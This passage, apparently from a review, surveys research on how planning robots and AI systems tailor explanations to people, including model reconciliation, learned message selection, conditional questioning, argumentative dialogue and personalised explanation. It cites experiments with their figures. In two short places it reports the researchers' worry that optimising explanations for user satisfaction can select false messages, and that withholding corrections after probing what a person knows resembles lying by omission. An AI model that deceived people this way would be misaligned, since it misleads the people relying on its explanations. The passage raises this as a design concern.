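Adjusting the weights also can't add an extra item that the person wants. As long as every item has a positive cost, the lowest-cost explanation contains only the items needed to make it complete. Lowering the cost of "the ceiling is cracked" won't get the ceiling into an explanation of the rescue robot's route, because the explanation is complete without it and including it would still raise the total cost. A negative cost could represent the commander's wish to hear about the ceiling, but the search would need changing, because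 it stops at the first complete explanation, which works only if further items always add to the cost.

Marking the item as required is easier, and the program has to do this before it starts searching. Suppose the person insists on hearing B. If the program finds {A} and then adds B, the resulting explanation, {A, B}, makes the plan look impossible because the robot never seems to crouch. If it starts with B and looks for the minimal addition that completes the explanation, it finds {B, C}.

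In the experiments for their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues treated all corrections as equally important, so the results can't show whether people prefer weighted explanations. The method also needs a cost for every item and every person, and a fixed cost can't represent cases where hearing one item makes another unnecessary.

### Learning which steps remain puzzling

A system can learn how the items in an explanation combine from people's reactions to them. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) did this in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* without writing down anyone's beliefs in a planning language.

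Their example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a dispatch chute. It recharges at a docking station, where it also has to take fragile boxes for inspection. A new employee sees the robot make a detour to the station and wonders why. Asking the employee which step is puzzling isn't enough to determine what to tell them. If the robot says that the station recharges its battery, an employee who thinks the battery is full still won't understand the detour.

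The system therefore collects reactions in advance. People watch the robot work after receiving a random selection of messages, and label each step as understandable or puzzling. From these labels, a program learns to predict L(step, M), which is 1 if the step would make sense to someone who has received the set of messages M and 0 if it would not. To explain a series of steps, the system picks the set of messages with the lowest value of

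Cost(M) + α × Σ [1 − L(step, M)]

The sum counts the steps that would still be puzzling, and α is the highest cost the designer will accept to clear up one of them. Suppose that each message has a cost of 1, that the detour is the only puzzling step, and that α is 2. Saying nothing scores 2, one message that clears up the detour scores 1, and two messages that clear it up together score 2, so the system sends one message because that gives the lowest score. If α were 0.5, saying nothing would score 0.5 and the system would leave the employee puzzled, whereas a complete explanation would clear up the detour whatever the cost.

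After a trial with simulated users, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They taught everyone the same basic facts, such as that the robot has to take the shortest route and that a green battery sign means a full battery. Participants then watched eight runs in which the robot had a full battery and a fragile box. They saw the first run without explanation, then received messages from a set of seven in random order.

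The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first run. They used the labels from the other 38 to train a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of simple tests. The tree scored 0.935 in tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest.

That score is hard to interpret, because Sreedharan and colleagues don't report how many steps people found puzzling. If nearly all the robot's steps weren't puzzling, a program that labelled every step understandable would also score well.

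For the fragile box, the decision tree predicted that people would find the detour puzzling without any messages, but would understand it after learning that the box was fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. It also predicted that the message about inspection would be enough alone, since people could work out that the box was fragile. A minimally complete explanation needs more items here, because the planning model can't infer a missing fact from the robot's behaviour.

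The decision tree also predicted that people would accept the robot's occasional slips without explanation, although nobody had told them at the start that it could slip. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that this was because a slip hardly affected the plan. Few participants saw a slip before receiving a message about slipping, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a system may not need to correct a gap in someone's knowledge if nothing they care about depends on it.

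The method assumes that the people who supplied the labels resemble the person who gets the explanation. Dropping the seven participants who weren't puzzled made the group more alike, but a real warehouse will have employees like them, who would get a message they don't need. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into groups, learning a separate model for each, and working out a new user's group from their reactions. The method also assumes that the order of the messages doesn't matter, although in the Fetch example it does, at least until the person has heard all three items.

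This method can select false messages. Sreedharan and colleagues call the resemblance between producing useful explanations and producing lies "troubling". A designer can restrict the messages to facts in the robot's own model, but that doesn't remove the danger of optimising for people's satisfaction.

### Allowing for doubt about what the person believes

A system that models a person's beliefs can record which ones it is unsure about. In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues mark some facts as possibly part of the person's mental model and give each a probability. Three such facts allow eight mental models, and four allow sixteen.

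The system can then look for one explanation that is complete in every possible model, called a *conformant explanation*. It only needs to search the two most extreme models. The most restrictive one includes every obstacle that is in doubt, so a plan that works there works in all the others. The most permissive one includes none of these obstacles, so if there is no better plan there, there is none in any other model. With sixteen possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for searching each model separately, but with two models it saved no time.

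The designer can also settle for an explanation that is complete in most of the likely mental models. Sreedharan and colleagues define the *robustness* of an explanation as the total probability of the models in which it is complete. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, but a designer who accepted 0.95 could leave out items that only an unusual commander would need.

A robot that covers every possibility may tell people things they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues warn can annoy them and reduce their trust. The robot could instead ask questions first. A *conditional explanation* is a plan for a conversation in which the person's answers determine what the robot asks or says next.

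Suppose the Fetch robot isn't sure whether the person already knows B, that moving requires crouching. The explanation {A} fails for someone who knows B, while {B, C} works in both cases but has two items. If the robot asks first, it can give only C to someone who knows B and only A to someone who doesn't. The explanation is then one item shorter than {B, C}, but the person has to answer a question.

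The wording of the question also matters. "Did you know that the robot has to crouch before it moves?" reveals B. Someone who answers "no" has now learned B, so A alone is no longer enough, and the robot has to give C. The person ends up with B and C, as if the robot hadn't asked. Sreedharan and colleagues use a question of this form as their example, in which the robot asks whether the commander is aware that a path has collapsed. An open question, such as "What does the robot have to do before it moves?", doesn't reveal B but takes more effort to answer.

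They compared the two approaches on 30 planning problems, ten in each of three domains. Each problem had three doubtful facts, and a program always answered the questions correctly, using a simulated person's model. The averages below are calculated from their results for the individual problems.

| Average per problem | Blocksworld | Logistics | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in one explanation for all models | 3.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
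| Items in the explanation if the system may ask first | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Questions asked | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Questions and items together | 4.8 | 6.4 | 2.6 |

Letting the system ask questions made the explanation shorter in 17 of the 30 problems and never made it longer. But if each question counts as one item, the total the person had to deal with rose in 19 problems, stayed the same in seven and fell in four. In two of those four the system asked no questions, so asking can't have caused the reduction there.

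Over all 30 problems, 49 questions were associated with a saving of 23 items. On these figures, asking first is worthwhile only if a question burdens the person less than about half as much as an item does. A quick yes-or-no question about a corridor may be that easy, but a question about how the robot's joints work probably isn't.

The search settings also affect how often the robot asks questions. A standard search adds up the costs of both possible answers, and one of them often leads to everything the robot would have said anyway, so asking gets a high total cost. Sreedharan and colleagues counted the lower cost in full and multiplied the higher one by 0.4, which makes the search more likely to choose a question.

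Their third method guesses what the person believes, finds an explanation that fits, and then checks the guesses with the person. It found its first answer in 5 to 29 seconds, whereas the other two methods took almost half an hour on the slowest problem. It used an average of 4.7 questions and items combined per problem, nearly the same as the 4.6 for conditional explanations. But the quality varied, and in one Blocksworld problem it gave nine items where two were enough.

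A robot that asks questions so that it can say less can also look underhand, because it finds out what the person doesn't know and then leaves some of it uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as lying by omission, though they add that people also select which reasons to give.

The robot may have to explain a plan to several people at once. It can give the whole team a single conformant explanation, which covers everyone's mental model. In one example, a commander outside the building and a colleague inside it have different mistaken beliefs about the passages. The robot gives both of them three corrections, one of which only the colleague needs. A separate explanation would be shorter for the commander, but Sreedharan and colleagues warn that separate explanations may be inconsistent and confuse the team.

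### Letting the person ask

A person can steer an explanation more directly by choosing what to ask next. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, describe a system that doesn't need a mental model of the person to start. The person asks why something is so, and the system gives an argument. The person can then question one of its premises or object to it, and the system responds if it can. The dialogue ends when the person has nothing left to question or dispute. The goal is for the person to understand the system's reasoning, even if they still disagree with it.

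They tested a simple version on 97 people, using a story about a household robot called Roomie that won't connect to the internet. Everyone began by asking why it was disconnected. One group got a single explanation, which a program had computed on the assumption that people knew what the introduction had told them. The other group could choose from four ready-made follow-up questions and stop when they liked. All participants then took a four-question multiple-choice quiz, with a bonus for correct answers, and rated their satisfaction.

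| Group | People | Correct answers (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue: asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue: asked several questions | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The very large difference in quiz scores is probably because the quiz covered facts that the single explanation had left out. Each question had four possible answers, so someone guessing at random would get one right on average, but the first group did much worse. Two misleading clues from the introduction also reappeared among the wrong answers: the app showed Roomie as connected, and a flashing light suggested that the internet port was in use.

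People who could ask for those facts learned them, which is an advantage of dialogue when the system can't tell what someone wants to know. But no group received the same information in one longer message, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of asking from the benefit of being told more. The satisfaction score has a similar problem, since one of its three statements was about wanting to ask more questions. People also chose whether to ask several questions, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

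Vasileiou and colleagues also simulated dialogues between two programs, one standing in for the person. The dialogues nearly always brought that program's knowledge closer to the system's than a single explanation did. This similarity tends to rise as the system says more, so it can't show that the extra information was worth having. In the largest simulations, a dialogue took up to 556 moves, far more than any person would put up with.

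### Following preferences or preventing mistakes

A system that learns what someone likes may give them explanations that don't help. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, studied this problem with people directing a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction the system suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a picture with the important areas highlighted, or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for these contained a clue, such as a reference to the weather, that participants had learned to look for.

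In a first study with 30 people, participants liked explanations written as sentences best, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions with them than with highlighted pictures. Decision trees were the least popular and took the longest to read, but people made fewer mistakes in a row with them. The researchers found no sign that people did best with the kind of explanation they preferred.

They then built a system that kept two sets of probabilities for each person. One, P, favoured the kinds of explanation the person had said they wanted to see again. The other, T, favoured the kinds that had led to fewer mistakes. The system chose an explanation at random using a mixture of the two:

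λ × P + (1 − λ) × T

A neural network predicted which way the person would turn. If it predicted that the person would turn the correct way, λ was the probability it gave to that turn. If it predicted a wrong turn, λ was 1 minus that probability. The system therefore followed the person's preferences when a mistake was unlikely and prioritized performance when a mistake was likely.

Silva and colleagues tested this on 60 people, each of whom tried the balanced system and one alternative. A system that followed only people's preferences got more positive feedback during the task than the balanced one. But its users followed more wrong suggestions, took longer routes, and afterwards seemed to think it had suited their preferences less well. The balanced system also did better than one that chose explanations at random.

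The balanced system was not detectably better or worse than one that considered only performance or one that always used sentences. With 60 people spread over four comparisons, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, a designer who already knows which kind of explanation works best may gain little from personalising it.

The experiment varied the kind of explanation, not the amount, but a rescue robot could use the same formula to choose between a short explanation and a full one. Suppose it would choose a short one 80% of the time based on the commander's feedback alone, and 30% of the time based on the commander's past mistakes alone. The robot would then give a short explanation 75% of the time at λ = 0.9 and 40% of the time at λ = 0.2. To set λ, though, the robot has to recognise a mistake in advance. The simulated car's system could do that because it always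 had access to the best route, but the rescue robot may be unable to tell whether sending medics is right.

### Adding detail in layers

A system can also start with a short explanation and let the person open further layers of detail, so someone in a hurry can read only the first line. The commander might first see "The east corridor is clear", then a comparison with the loading bay, then the full list of changes to the map.

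A layered explanation should make sense wherever the person stops. In the Fetch example, the robot can start with A, add C, and finish with B, because the plan is optimal in the person's mental model after each step. If it starts with A and adds B next, anyone who stops after the second layer will think the plan impossible. Each layer has to form a complete explanation together with the layers before it, so the designer can't simply sort the items by importance.

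Language models make it easy to write the same explanation at several levels. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains a classifier's medical predictions to three kinds of reader. Machine-learning engineers get technical measurements, experts in the subject get the vocabulary of their own field, and people with no technical background get plain language with examples. Readers can then ask follow-up questions in a chat.

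In the evaluation, a language model rather than human participants rated explanations of 200 cases from each of two medical datasets. Its average scores for the different readers and methods ranged from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Corrales and colleagues say they still need to check these ratings with people.

The system also used the same amount of text for subject experts as for non-technical readers, to within about 1%. Those counts include the language model's input as well as its output, so they don't measure how much a person would have to read. But they suggest that the two versions differed more in wording than in length.

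Some evidence from people supports explanation by conversation. Corrales and colleagues cite TalkToModel, an earlier system that uses a language model to restate explanations of a classifier on request. Most of the clinicians and machine-learning professionals in its evaluation preferred it to an ordinary dashboard. However, a designer can't infer from this preference how much detail to put in the first layer.

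### Can people tell a system what they need?

All of these methods depend on people's answers, labels or choices, which take effort to collect. A robot makes its explanation worse if it asks the commander three questions to spare them one item. In the warehouse study, other people gave their reactions beforehand, so the employee who gets the explanation doesn't have to answer any questions. A system can also skip any question whose answer wouldn't change what it says. In the Fetch example, the robot doesn't need to ask about B if it is going to give {B, C} anyway.

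What people need also changes. A commander who has heard three times that the east corridor is clear doesn't need to hear it again, and one who wanted details in a quiet hour may want a single line during an emergency. A model trained once on other people's reactions won't adjust to either change. Silva and colleagues' system updated its probabilities as each person worked. This helps, but the system needed two practice drives first. A robot that explains itself to the same commander twice a week would learn slowly and might be adapting to outdated preferences. It could at least record what it has already told the commander and ask whether the commander is short of time.

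Facts that people don't know to ask about are harder to deal with. In Vasileiou and colleagues' dialogue system, after the opening question, the person can only question or dispute something the system has already said. If the robot has never mentioned the ceiling, the commander can't raise it by questioning a premise. The 11 people who stopped after one question about Roomie averaged 1.18 correct answers, hardly better than guessing, although they could have kept asking and had a bonus to gain from it.

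Ready-made questions help with this because they show people what they can ask, and the headings of unopened layers could do the same. A commander who sees "Ceiling" and "Width of the gap" listed under a one-line explanation may realise that both matter to the medics. If leaving out a fact could endanger someone, the designer can mark it as required, so that it appears whatever the person has preferred in the past. These solutions work only if the designer has thought of the ceiling beforehand.
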